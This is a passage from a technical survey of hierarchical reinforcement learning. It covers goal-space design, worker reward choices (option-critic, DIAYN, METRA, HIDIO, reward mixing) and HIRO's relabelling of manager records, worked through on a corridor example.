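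Including one unnecessary feature in the goal space can stop a hierarchy from learning at all. In *Hierarchical Policy Learning is Sensitive to Goal Space Design*, Dwiel, Candadai and colleagues (2019) started with a goal space that worked and damaged it in controlled ways. In their two tasks, a simulated robot arm had to move its gripper to a random position, or pick up an object and place it at a random position. The original goals were x, y and z coordinates. The team rotated two of the axes by 45 degrees, added a little random noise, or added a fourth coordinate that was always zero, like the unused outputs of an autoencoder. They also tested every combination of these changes.

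They ran each version with both a single goal-conditioned policy and Hierarchical Actor-Critic, a two-level hierarchy in which a manager sets goals for a worker that is also a goal-conditioned policy.

| Change to the goal space | Single policy | Two-level hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated axes | No effect | No effect |
| Noise | Slower learning | Negligible effect |
| Extra coordinate, always zero | No effect | No success after 100 epochs, against 10 epochs without it |

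Because the single policy still worked with the extra coordinate, Dwiel and colleagues concluded that the manager was the source of the problem. The manager could set each coordinate of a goal anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, but the worker could only ever produce a zero in the fourth. A goal counted as reached within a distance of 0.1, so if the manager set the fourth coordinate to 0.08, the worker had to get within 0.06 of the target in the other three.

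The team then removed the extra coordinate from the manager's own goal and left it only in the commands to the worker. All ten trials still failed. Two standard remedies, a penalty for unreachable commands and a form of relabelling (replacing a stored command with what the worker achieved), did not fix the problem either. A designer who tests a goal space on the worker alone can therefore miss this failure, though results from one algorithm on two fairly simple tasks don't show how common it is.

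### How much a compressed goal space can cost

Leaving features out carries the opposite risk, that the manager can no longer specify the behaviour it needs. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) proves a limit on how much reward this can lose, by comparing two hierarchies that each have the best possible manager. In one, the manager can trigger any behaviour lasting c steps. In the other, it can only issue goals, which are points in a space produced by an encoder f. The theorem bounds the second hierarchy's sub-optimality, defined as the largest gap between the two in expected discounted task reward across all starting states.

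The bound depends on how well the goal space can describe the effects of behaviour. A second function, φ, assigns a goal to each pair of a starting state s and a behaviour π. Together, f and φ imply a prediction K of where the agent will be after each of the next c steps:

K(s′ | s, π) ∝ ρ(s′) · exp(−D(f(s′), φ(s, π)))

Here ρ(s′) is a fixed background probability for the state s′, and D is a distance in the goal space. States whose codes lie near the assigned goal are likely, and others are unlikely. The mismatch between K and the true outcomes is a weighted average, over the c steps, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts another. If this mismatch is at most ε²/8 for every starting state and every behaviour, then

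sub-optimality ≤ 2γ · R_max · ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᶜ))

where R_max is the size of the largest reward the environment can give in one step. The theorem assumes a worker that perfectly maximises a slightly modified closeness reward. One extra term favours states with a high background probability, and another favours behaviours with varied outcomes.

The proof is easier to follow for a single command. The manager issues the goal that φ assigns to the behaviour an unrestricted manager would choose. By assumption, the outcomes of that behaviour are close to K. With the modified reward, the worker picks the behaviour whose outcomes are closest to K, so they are at least as close as those of the unrestricted manager's choice. The two behaviours therefore lead to similar states and, since reward depends only on states, earn similar rewards. Discounting keeps the small differences from adding up without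 limit over later commands.

With γ = 0.99 and c = 10, the right-hand side is about 2,071 · R_max · ε. The gap can never exceed 200 · R_max in any goal space, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.097. Nachum and colleagues also train f and φ to reduce the average mismatch over stored experience, whereas the theorem requires the worst-case mismatch to be small. The result is best treated as a reason to train the encoder this way, since it gives little idea of how well a particular robot will perform.

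The condition on f and φ does not involve the task reward, so a goal space that satisfies it must distinguish all the outcomes the agent can bring about, including ones the current task ignores. Suppose the encoder leaves out the cup, and the background probability of a spilled cup is one half at every position. Then the mismatch is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, for any behaviour that reliably keeps the cup full. The theorem is informative in the example above only if the mismatch is below about 0.0012.

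The analysis treats a goal only as a label for the behaviour it triggers, so the theorem guarantees reward but not that a person could read the goals.

Nachum and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot that had to get round a U-shaped corridor and push blocks. On all but the simplest tasks, only their learned goal space performed nearly as well as hand-picked x and y coordinates. Most alternatives made no progress, including using the whole observation as the goal and learning the features end to end from the task reward.

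They also checked which features the encoder had kept. In a task where the robot pushed a block through the corridor, they altered either the robot's or the block's coordinates in recorded observations and measured how much the code changed. It changed more when they altered the block's coordinates. A designer can run the same check on the cup by changing "full" to "spilled" in a recorded state and seeing whether the code changes. If it doesn't, no reward based on distance in that goal space can penalize a spill.

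### Goals as sets of states

A goal can also be a set of states, such as "anywhere in the top-left quarter, moving right". The worker succeeds by entering any state in the set. In the cup example, the set could contain the single state "at cell 8 with a full cup". If the worker gets a reward of 1 for being in the set and 0 otherwise, running never earns the reward, and the designer doesn't have to choose a weight w. But walking doesn't earn it within five steps either, because it only reaches cell 7. The command has to last at least six steps for the worker to be rewarded for carrying the cup carefully.

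Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, in *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Set-Based Reachability Analysis*, introduced GARA, an algorithm that learns such sets during training. In their mazes, the state consists of the agent's position and its velocity along each axis. GARA starts with one set that contains every state and first separates the states that the agent visits often from the rest. It then keeps splitting sets according to what the worker can do from them:

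1. A neural network learns to predict where the worker will be after k steps, given its current state and the set it is trying to reach.
2. A verification tool computes an approximate range of these predictions for a whole starting set at once.
3. If the predicted outcomes lie almost entirely inside the target set, or almost entirely outside it, GARA leaves the starting set alone.
4. Otherwise, GARA cuts the starting set in half along one feature and repeats the test on each half.

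The result is a collection of boxes, each defined by ranges of position and velocity. In a U-shaped maze, GARA split only the top-left region by velocity, because the worker could reliably reach the other half of the maze from there only if it was already moving right. A person can read a goal from the limits of its box, and each split between boxes reflects a difference in what the worker could reach. Zadem and colleagues also describe the goals as a graph, with the boxes as points and an arrow wherever the worker can get from one to another.

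Averaged over 20 runs, GARA's success rate approached that of a hierarchy with hand-drawn regions. The 2018 system of Nachum and colleagues, which used raw states as goals, did not solve the maze in the same time. GARA also learned a four-room maze faster when it started with the sets from the U-shaped maze. The team based its claim that people can interpret the sets on its own inspection of the boxes, not on a test with readers. The state had only four features, and a box with limits on 30 features would be much harder to understand.

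GARA's early sets are large and may be far away, which makes them hard for the worker to reach. Zadem, Mover and Nguyen (2024), in *Reconciling Spatial and Temporal Abstractions for Goal Representation*, therefore added a middle level. The top level picks a set, the middle level picks a specific state that helps the agent reach it, and the worker heads for that state. A person reading only the top level sees the set but not the worker's immediate target.

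This later system, STAR, controlled a four-legged robot with a state of about 30 features, though the designers still chose which of them the goals could use. In one maze, part of the route opened only when the robot stood on a certain spot and faced a camera, so the goals had to include its orientation as well as its position. STAR learned to solve this maze, but a rival method that learned its own goal space did not, probably because it favoured features that change slowly and a robot's orientation can change quickly.

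### Learned goal spaces since 2025

One weakness of learned encoders is that they give a definite code even to states the agent has hardly visited. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a system that learns a probability distribution over encoders instead of a single encoder. More recent work has focused on what information the code should hold.

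Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe a goal by the number of steps needed to reach it from each state. In the empty corridor, cell 5 becomes the list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A light that flickers regardless of what the agent does has no effect on these numbers, so the ideal code omits it. The code does record whether the cup is full or spilled if nobody can refill it, because "cell 8 with a full cup" is then unreachable from every state with a spilled cup. Their practical version learns approximate distances and improved goal-reaching across 20 simulated tasks.

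Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, show that knowing the distance to the goal may not be enough for a worker. A worker at cell 5 is one step from both cell 4 and cell 6. The code "one step away" is enough to predict the value of either goal perfectly, but not for the worker to know whether to go left or right. The full list of distances used by Park and colleagues does separate the two cells. They call a code action-sufficient if, once the worker knows the current state and the code, knowing the original goal would add no information about the best action. In symbols, this is I(A; G | S, Z) = 0, where A is the best action, G the goal, S the state and Z the code.

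Many hierarchies take their goal codes from a network trained to predict value. Hyeon and colleagues instead trained the goal encoder together with the worker, so the encoder learned to keep whatever helped predict good actions. They compared four kinds of goal in the same hierarchy, on simulated tasks with two or three cubes. The agents learned from recorded data, which came in "play" and "noisy" versions.

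| What the worker receives | Two cubes, play | Two cubes, noisy | Three cubes, play | Three cubes, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw target state | 27% | 24% | 23% | 6% |
| Code trained to reconstruct the goal | 35% | not reported | 24% | not reported |
| Code trained to predict value | 26% | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| Code trained with the worker | 42% | 29% | 41% | 19% |

The raw target state contains all the information the worker could need, but it did worse than the code trained with the worker. Hyeon and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant detail that is hard for the manager to predict, which fits what Dwiel and colleagues found with a single useless coordinate. With camera images, success on the cube task was 53% with the code trained with the worker and 5% with the value-based code. But a better goal space did not always give the hierarchy an advantage over a flat method, which reached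 69% on the two-cube play data.

In mazes, the quality of the goal code seems to matter much less. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues computed exact distances for the codes proposed by Park and colleagues, then gradually corrupted them. Across 16 settings in one large maze, average success stayed within 7.6 percentage points of the result with exact distances. By contrast, giving the policy a richer encoding of its own position raised one algorithm's success in that maze from 32% to 84%. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports only a slight gain in mazes from training the goal code together with the policies.

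These results are compatible with those of Hyeon and colleagues. Sakib and colleagues tested flat policies, with no manager that had to produce the codes. They also drew the noise once and kept it fixed, so a policy could probably still learn which code stood for which goal. In contrast, a value-based encoding can give two goals the same code, and the worker then cannot learn to tell them apart.

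Other recent systems build the choice of features into the hierarchy. Like ID-WM, *H-JEPA* (2026) passes the upper level's predicted states down as subgoals. The lower level encodes its own predictions with the upper level's encoder before comparing them with the subgoal, so it can change anything that this encoder discards. *Hierarchical Goal Abstractions via Learned Subset Relations* proposes a learned space in which some goals contain others, so that an agent can use both specific and general goals.

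Bagaria and colleagues let the agent find a few relevant features for each goal. Their agent explores until it meets a state that is much more novel than others from the same stretch of experience. It then works out which parts of the image account for the novelty, for example by replacing one part at a time with its counterpart from a less novel state and checking whether the novelty falls. The new goal tests only those parts. On three tasks with image input, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, this method outperformed flat agents and a hierarchy that found its goals the same way but compared whole images.

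The narrower goals apply in more situations because the worker may leave anything they don't mention in any condition. But novelty is a poor guide to what people want kept intact. A cup that has been full all along is not novel, so a goal based on novelty would probably not mention it.

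## Choosing the worker's reward

The goal space determines what a command can specify, but a worker learns to follow commands only if doing so increases its reward. Most hierarchies use one of four rewards for the worker: the task reward alone, a reward for reaching the commanded state, a reward for behavior that reveals which command it received, or a mixture that includes the task reward.

A reward for reaching a state ties the command firmly to an outcome. In the corridor, the "reach 5" worker lost 3 points for walking on to cell 7, and it would lose them whatever the overall task was. A worker that learns only from the task reward faces no such penalty.

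### Task reward only

In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) showed how to learn options from the task reward alone. The designer chooses only the number of options. Training adjusts each option's policy, its stopping rule and the manager's choices together to increase the discounted task reward.

The update to the stopping rule depends on the option's advantage:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

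Here Q(s, o) is the expected return from continuing option o in state s, and V(s) is the expected return from letting the manager choose again. Training makes the option more likely to stop in that state if the advantage is negative, and more likely to continue if it is positive.

Suppose the corridor task gives a reward of 1 for reaching cell 10 and then ends, with γ = 0.9, and the agent has two options. From cell 7, option 1 walks right and reaches the end in three steps, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. Option 2 still steps left before turning round, so it takes five steps, for a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Both options learn from the same reward, so option 2 will also learn to go right if the manager keeps trying it. The two options then have the same value in every cell, so the manager gains nothing by choosing between them, and reading its command doesn't help a person predict what the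 agent will do.

In one form of collapse, the manager stops choosing option 2 before it has improved, so option 2 gets no more practice and option 1 performs the whole task. In the other form, each option ends after a single step. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) points out that both forms turn the agent into a flat one.

The stopping rule pushes the agent towards constant switching. If the manager always picks the best option, V(s) equals the highest Q-value, so no option can have a positive advantage. At cell 7, option 2's advantage of −0.15 makes it more likely to stop, while option 1's advantage of 0 leaves its probability of stopping unchanged. Training can therefore shorten options but never lengthen them. Bacon and colleagues saw options shrink in their Atari experiments and gave a more general reason, which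 is that single-step actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process, so the task reward gives the agent no incentive to keep an option running.

Options trained this way can still specialise. In the four-room grid, the learned options stopped more often near doorways, although nobody had marked the doorways as subgoals. When the experimenters moved the goal, the agent recovered faster than two flat agents. On *Seaquest*, an agent with two options used one mainly for going up and the other for going down. But the reward doesn't require options to specialise, so a designer has to check after training whether they have.

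### What a cost for switching achieves

The usual remedy for constant switching is to penalize it. Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage in their Atari experiments, which makes an option continue unless another is better by more than that margin. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) derived the same kind of margin from a penalty η that the agent receives whenever an option ends. They justified the penalty by the computation that a new decision takes.

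In the simpler of their two versions, the stopping rule uses A(s, o) + η. With η = 0.1, option 2's score at cell 7 is −0.05, and training still makes it more likely to stop. With η = 0.2, the score is +0.05, so option 2 learns to continue even though option 1 is better. If the designer multiplies the task reward by ten, the advantage becomes −1.5 and neither value of η makes much difference. A value that works in one environment may therefore be too small or too large in another.

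On Atari games, the probability of ending an option rose quickly to 100% when there was no cost. With a cost, the agent playing *Amidar*, a game on a grid of paths, kept the same option along a path and ended it at certain junctions. Harb and colleagues tried nine combinations of cost and discounting, and the scores varied widely.

| Game | No switching cost | Best score with a cost | Worst score with a cost |
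|---|---|---|---|
| *Amidar* | 512 | 880 | 285 |
| *Asterix* | 1,950 | 8,700 | 700 |
| *Breakout* | 395 | 430 | 182 |
| *Hero* | 2,625 | 20,100 | 0 |

In every game, the agent without a cost scored lower than the best setting and higher than the worst. Some of this spread may be noise, since each setting has only one score per game.

A switching penalty is easier to set when switching itself takes time or other resources. Shen and Henderson (2026), in *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, applied the option-critic to a language model with many sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process each word or word fragment. Loading a different set of experts into memory takes time, so they treated each set as an option and penalized changing it. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, the switching rate fell from over 50% to below 5%, while the model kept up to 90% of its original accuracy.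 The longer options reduce memory traffic whether or not a person can say what each set of experts does.

Longer options can also make an agent perform worse. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) compares several costs in the four-room grid. One favours long options because it shrinks as an option lasts longer. The paper's own cost is the gap in value between the current option and the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is at least as good.

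| Switching cost | Average steps to the goal | Average steps per option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 1.5 |
| Fixed at 0.005 | 33.0 | 1.7 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| Shrinks with the option's duration | 68.7 | 27.3 |
| Gap in value | 19.1 | 3.0 |

The duration-based cost produced options that lasted about 27 steps, but the agent took more than twice as long to reach the goal as it did with no cost. Basing the cost on the value gap gave the shortest routes. It also helped when the experimenters moved the goal in Pinball, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles. Over the next ten episodes, the agent succeeded 52% of the time, against 18% with a fixed cost and 15% with the duration-based cost. The old options had lost value, so the cost of leaving them fell.

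None of these switching penalties gives the two corridor options different meanings. Once both options go right, a fixed penalty makes the agent keep whichever one it chose first, so a single option does everything instead of the agent switching constantly. A penalty based on the value gap between the options is zero, because they have the same value. Ammoura and colleagues say their results do not show that the options specialised in meaningful ways.

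*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) questioned whether the option-critic benefits from options that last more than one step. In the four-room grid, agents with more options reach the goal faster. To test whether longer behaviours explain this, Liu and Jing forced the agent to choose a new option after every step. In a version of the task with a penalty of 1 for each step, the ordinary agent needed about 960 steps with one option and 117 with eight, while the agent forced to choose at every step needed about 960 and 123. With the original sparse reward, the learned stopping rule reduced the number of steps by 12% to 24% when there were two options, but increased it by 11% to 37% when there were eight.

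Extra options helped because of a fault in how each option learned. The original settings multiplied small differences in estimated value by 250 before they reached the option's policy. In many cells, an option therefore committed to the first action that looked good and stopped trying the others. A typical option had committed to a wrong action in about three-fifths of cells. The extra options served mostly as backups. Adding them didn't improve any single option, but the chance that all of them were wrong in the same cell fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight.

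Liu and Jing then added random actions halfway through training in the sparse-reward task. The agent with a single option went from 307 steps to 55 and improved in all 350 runs, while the agent with eight options became slightly slower. These figures come from a small grid and the option-critic's original settings, though more exploration also fixed the learning problem in tests with neural networks. The finding is discouraging for someone reading the commands, because "option 3" may mean only that option 3's policy happens to work in the current cell.

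### A reward for being distinguishable

A designer can make the commands informative by rewarding the worker for making them easy to predict. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) does this with a method called DIAYN, which uses no task reward. At the start of each episode, the program picks a skill number z at random, and the worker follows that skill until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, predicts z from each state. The worker receives more reward when the prediction is correct, and the discriminator learns from the states the worker visits.

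The reward comes from mutual information, which measures how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the skill:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the skill before anyone sees the state, and H(Z | S) is what remains afterwards. Written as averages, H(Z) is the average of −log p(z), and H(Z | S) is the average of −log p(z | s). Subtracting one from the other gives

I(S; Z) = the average of log p(z | s) − log p(z)

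The true probability p(z | s) is hard to calculate, because it depends on how often every skill visits every state. DIAYN replaces it with the discriminator's estimate q(z | s). On average, the estimate can only make the total smaller, so raising the new total raises a lower limit on the mutual information. The worker's reward for a single state is therefore

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

With two equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.5 and −log p(z) is about 0.69. If the two skills never visit the same states, a good discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 1, so q(z | s) = 1 and the reward is 0.69 at every step. If the skills behave identically, the discriminator can't distinguish them, so q(z | s) = 0.5 and the reward is 0. In a state where the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is about 0.59.

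The term log p(z) is a constant here, but removing it would change what the worker learns. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the reward would be negative at every step unless the discriminator was certain. The worker would then do best by ending the episode as soon as it could. With the term included, the reward is positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance.

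In the corridor, skill 1 might stay in cells 0 to 4 and skill 2 in cells 6 to 10. Each would earn 0.69 per step. If the two skills swapped areas and the discriminator swapped its guesses, every reward would stay the same, so training favours neither arrangement. With ten skills, there are 3,628,800 equally good ways to assign the numbers. A person can predict a lot about where the agent will go from a skill number learned this way, but only after watching what the skill does. The same number may mean something else after the next training run.

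DIAYN also avoids one cause of collapse by keeping every skill equally likely to be practised throughout training. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned how often to practise each skill. The more distinctive skills came up more often and so improved more, and the method was soon practising only a handful.

### Distinguishable but hardly different

Being easy to tell apart is a weak requirement, since two skills that stand still at cells 4 and 5 also earn the full 0.69. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore give each skill a small bonus for acting randomly. Skills that wander at random from neighbouring cells would soon visit the same cells, so they do better by keeping to separate areas. The researchers proved that, for two skills on a square grid, giving each skill half the grid comes close to the best possible total, and that the gap shrinks as the grid grows.

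This method taught a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. A four-legged robot learned to walk along many kinds of curve, though none of its skills produced a straight path. Eysenbach and colleagues then trained a manager to choose among the skills, for 10 steps at a time on a hurdles task and 100 steps on a navigation task. The manager outperformed three flat methods on both tasks. The navigation results improved further when the discriminator received only the robot's centre of mass, because the skills then had to differ in where they moved the robot.

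A discriminator whose only input is position doesn't reward the worker for keeping a cup full, just as a goal space that contains only position doesn't. If the input also includes the cup's contents, two skills can follow the same route and still earn the full reward, because the discriminator can tell them apart when one spills the drink and the other doesn't.

Later work confirms that the random bonus is only a partial remedy. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) notes that methods of this kind tend to learn static skills and visit too few states. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) adds that they can earn the maximum reward even when the skills differ very little.

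METRA, a more recent method, rewards distance instead. As *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) sets out, its reward is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

where φ turns each state into a point in a learned space, s′ is the next state and z is the skill, now a direction in that space. A limit on how far φ can move in one step prevents the network from earning reward by stretching the space. If φ is simply the cell number in the corridor, the skill z = +1 earns exactly the "go right" reward. METRA has turned a skill number into a direction goal, and standing still no longer pays.

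METRA's reward handles repetitive movement poorly. Over a whole route, the rewards add up to the difference between the last point and the first, so a lap that ends where it began earns nothing in total. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* found that this made repetitive motions impossible to learn. DIAYN doesn't have this problem, because if a car drives laps in its own part of a car park, its position identifies its skill at every step.

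METRA also depends on having the right features. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports that METRA failed on a simulated humanoid with many joints unless the designers supplied extra movement data or limited the variables in which skills could differ. *UpSkill* (2026) uses a reward for distinguishable skills outside robotics, to make a language model's answers vary in structured ways.

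### Commands without states in HIDIO

Feudal Networks and the 2018 system of Nachum and colleagues both reward the worker for moving through a space of states. Zhang, Yu and Xu (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning by Discovering Intrinsic Options*, argue that this may be unnecessary, because a command does not have to refer to a place or a direction as long as the worker can turn it into a short sequence of useful actions. Their system, HIDIO, trains the manager on the task reward and the worker on a version of the distinguishability reward.

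The manager issues a new command u every few steps. It is a short list of numbers between −1 and 1, with no meaning at the start of training. The discriminator looks at what the worker has done since the command arrived and produces a guess f in the same form. The worker's reward at each step is

r = −‖f − u‖² − β log π(a | h, u)

The first part penalizes the worker by the squared distance between the guess and the real command. If the command is the single number 0.5, a guess of 0.4 lowers the reward by 0.01 and a guess of −0.5 lowers it by 1. The second part rewards unpredictable actions. π is the worker's policy, a is its action, h is its history since the command arrived, and the weight β is 0.01. As in DIAYN, the randomness is meant to prevent the worker from relying on tiny differences that the discriminator can detect.

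HIDIO differs from DIAYN in two ways that affect what a command can come to mean. A DIAYN skill lasts for a whole episode, while a HIDIO command can start wherever the previous one left the agent. DIAYN's discriminator also sees only states, because an observer can't detect some differences in action, such as how hard a robot grips a cup that does not move. Zhang and colleagues tried six kinds of input for HIDIO's discriminator and got generally good results from three: the worker's latest action with the state in which the command began, the latest action with the next state, and the change in state. The first two include actions, so with either of them, two commands can differ in how the robot moves even when the result looks the same.

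The team tested HIDIO on four simulated robot tasks in which the main reward came only with success:

- Pushing an object to a target with a robot arm, HIDIO succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The 2018 goal-reaching system learned much more slowly and never matched it.
- Moving the arm's gripper to a target, HIDIO solved the task. The closest rival, HiPPO, reached about 60% at best.
- Driving a wheeled robot to a goal past distracting objects, HIDIO succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, and every other method failed.
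- Pushing a ball into a goal with the wheeled robot, HIDIO succeeded 30% to 40% of the time, and the others learned poorly.

This is good evidence that a worker can be useful without reaching commanded states. It is weaker evidence that such a worker is better, because HIDIO differs from the goal-reaching system in much more than the form of its commands, and each result averages only three training runs. The comparison with HiPPO is a more direct test of the worker's reward. Commands have no preset meaning in either system, but HiPPO's worker learns from the task reward and HIDIO's does not. HIDIO outperformed HiPPO on all four tasks, although HiPPO also uses a different learning algorithm and a fixed list of options.

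After training, Zhang and colleagues ran whole episodes with a single fixed command. One command sent the wheeled robot around obstacles to the goal, and another made the arm sweep a puck in one direction. A person could build a dictionary of commands this way, but would have to start again after retraining, as with DIAYN's skill numbers.

### Hiding the task reward or mixing it in

HIDIO and most goal-reaching hierarchies follow the principle of reward hiding from Dayan and Hinton's feudal maze, in which the worker gets no reward for the task itself. The 2022 agent Director also does this by default. Feudal Networks instead add the task reward to the reward for following commands, which is weighted by α.

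In the corridor, the weight α determines whether the worker obeys a command that conflicts with the task reward. Suppose the agent is at cell 6 with the command "reach 5", and the task gives a reward of 10 for reaching cell 10, which ends the episode. Over the command's five steps, a worker that moves to cell 5 and stays there gets no distance penalty and no task reward. A worker that walks to cell 10 is 2, 3, 4 and then 5 cells from its target, so its penalty is 14α and its task reward is 10. If the worker counts only these five steps, it ignores the command whenever α is below 10/14, or about 0.71. Under reward hiding, it would obey however large the task reward was.

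A mixed reward can also improve the worker's choices. In the earlier puddle example, the dry route took two extra steps but avoided a task penalty of 3. The extra steps reduce the mixed reward by 2α, so the worker stays dry if α is below 1.5. Any weight between 0.71 and 1.5 gives the better behaviour in both examples. But if the task reward in the corridor example is 25 instead of 10, the worker obeys only if α is above 1.79, and no single weight works for both.

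The experimental evidence is mixed. Vezhnevets and colleagues found that Feudal Networks did better with the combined reward than with the intrinsic reward alone. But *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes an agent, Wayfarer, whose options never receive the task reward. Wayfarer set a new record on ten hard Atari games among agents that learn from a single stream of experience. It learns features of the screen that change slowly as it moves around, and trains two options for each feature, one to increase it and one to decrease it. Each option has the same fixed chance of ending at every step, so there is no learned stopping rule that could collapse.

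Wayfarer's main network learns from the task reward and can choose either one of these options or a basic action. It seems to use options mostly at the edge of familiar territory and to switch to basic actions once it knows an area. The options can therefore be imprecise without limiting the final score, whereas an imprecise worker would limit a manager that could act only through it.

A small student experiment at Stanford in 2026 shows what can happen in that case. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube and carry it to a target, and the manager could only set subgoals. When the worker also received the task reward, the agent learned to succeed every time. When the students gradually reduced that reward to zero, the agent's success rate stayed near zero. This is weak evidence against reward hiding, because it comes from two training runs on one short task that a flat agent solved easily.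 The successful worker may also have learned the task without relying much on the subgoals, so a high task score under mixed rewards does not show that the subgoals had any effect.

A designer who wants the worker to obey commands but avoid puddles can also split the task reward. The worker could lose reward for puddles, spills and collisions under every command, while only the manager earns the 10 for reaching the end of the corridor. This encourages careful routes without giving the worker any reward for walking past cell 5 towards cell 10. The designer still has to set the size of each penalty, and one that is too large would teach the worker to ignore any command it can only carry out by crossing a puddle.

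## Training the manager and the worker together

The worker's reward determines what each command means by the end of training. Until then, the same command can produce quite different behaviour as the worker learns, and the manager has to learn from these changing results.

Suppose the corridor worker starts at cell 2 with the command "+5". Early in training, it takes two steps to the right and then stands still, so the command ends at cell 4, where the task gives a reward of 1 for stopping. The agent stores the starting cell, the command, the reward and the final cell. Later, the worker learns to follow "+5" and walks to cell 7. The old record still links "+5" to the reward at cell 4, so a manager that learns from it will issue "+5" and miss the reward. This change in the effect of a command whose label stays the same is called meaning drift.

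An agent can avoid the problem by learning only from what the current worker has just done, as Feudal Networks do, but it then needs far more experience. Freezing a pretrained worker also helps if the designer knows in advance what the worker will have to do. Klissarov and colleagues call this kind of instability a fundamental challenge for hierarchies and say researchers still have a limited understanding of it.

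The form of the command affects how easily the agent can repair its old records. The command "+5" succeeds only if the agent ends five cells to the right, regardless of the worker. In the record above, the agent moved two cells, so the record shows both that the command failed and which command the worker did carry out. If the command had been "skill 3", the record would show no sign of a problem, because "skill 3" means whatever the third policy does at the time.

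Skill numbers are harder to repair, but the agent can work out which of its current skills would most probably have produced the recorded actions. Klissarov and colleagues list several methods that infer options in hindsight. The answer changes whenever the skills do, and there may be no good match. For example, if the current skills take the agent to cells 0, 5 and 10, none of them explains a walk from cell 2 to cell 4.

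### Relabelling in HIRO

The 2018 system of Nachum and colleagues, called HIRO, repairs the manager's records by relabelling them. It works as follows:

1. Every c steps, the manager observes the state s and outputs a desired change g, so the target is s + g. For a simulated four-legged robot, g covers the position of the body and of every joint.
2. When the agent moves to a new state s′, the remaining change becomes s + g − s′. A worker told "+5" at cell 2 has "+3" left when it reaches cell 4.
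3. The worker's reward for the step is −‖s + g − s′‖, which is minus the distance still to go.
4. When the manager learns from an old record, the program first looks for a command that would have made today's worker likely to take the recorded actions. It puts that command in place of the original.

The worker's records don't need this repair. Its reward depends only on the states and the target, so a recorded step towards cell 7 earns the same reward however much the policy changes.

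In the corridor example, the original command was "+5" and the recorded moves were right, right, stay, stay, stay. Suppose the current worker makes the move that fits its command with probability 0.9 and each of the other two moves with probability 0.05. The likelihood of the recorded moves under a command is the product of their five probabilities.

| Command | Moves that fit it at the recorded cells | Likelihood of the record |
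|---|---|---|
| "+5" | right, right, right, right, right | 0.9² × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0001 |
| "+3" | right, right, right, right, right | 0.9² × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0001 |
| "+2" | right, right, stay, stay, stay | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 |
| "+1" | right, stay, left, left, left | 0.9 × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.000006 |

HIRO therefore stores "+2", and the manager learns that "+2" from cell 2 leads to the reward at cell 4, which is true of the present worker. The command "+3" fits no better than "+5", because under "+3" a worker at cell 4 would still have one cell to go and should have moved right on each of the last three steps.

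A robot's actions are continuous, so HIRO scores a command by the squared differences between the recorded actions and those the current worker would choose. It can't try every command, so it tries ten: the original, the change in state that actually happened, and eight random variations on that change.

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO with the four-legged robot, or "ant", on tasks that included Ant Maze, Ant Push and Ant Fall. In Ant Maze, the robot walks round a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, it has to go round a block and push it sideways, because walking straight ahead would jam the block in its path. In Ant Fall, it has to push a block into a gap and cross on top of it. The best policies from ten million training steps succeeded 99%, 92% and 66% of the time, respectively. A single flat policy made almost no progress, and no version of the option-critic performed reasonably well.

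The team also replaced parts of HIRO with their counterparts from Feudal Networks. With a cosine reward, success on the three tasks fell to 16%, 6% and 7%, and with a learned goal space it was zero on all of them. Direction goals had beaten absolute goals in the changing latent space of Vezhnevets and colleagues, but in HIRO's fixed goal space, a reward for reaching a definite point worked much better than a reward for direction alone.

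Relabelling mattered mainly on the harder tasks. The hierarchy often did quite well without it, but did clearly worse on Ant Push and Ant Fall. Pretraining the worker for two million steps and then freezing it was worse on the harder navigation tasks, which require different movements at different stages. On Ant Gather, where the robot collects apples and avoids bombs, the frozen worker did better than the full system. Nachum and colleagues take this as a sign that relabelling leaves some of the problem unsolved.

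### Treating the worker as if it were perfect

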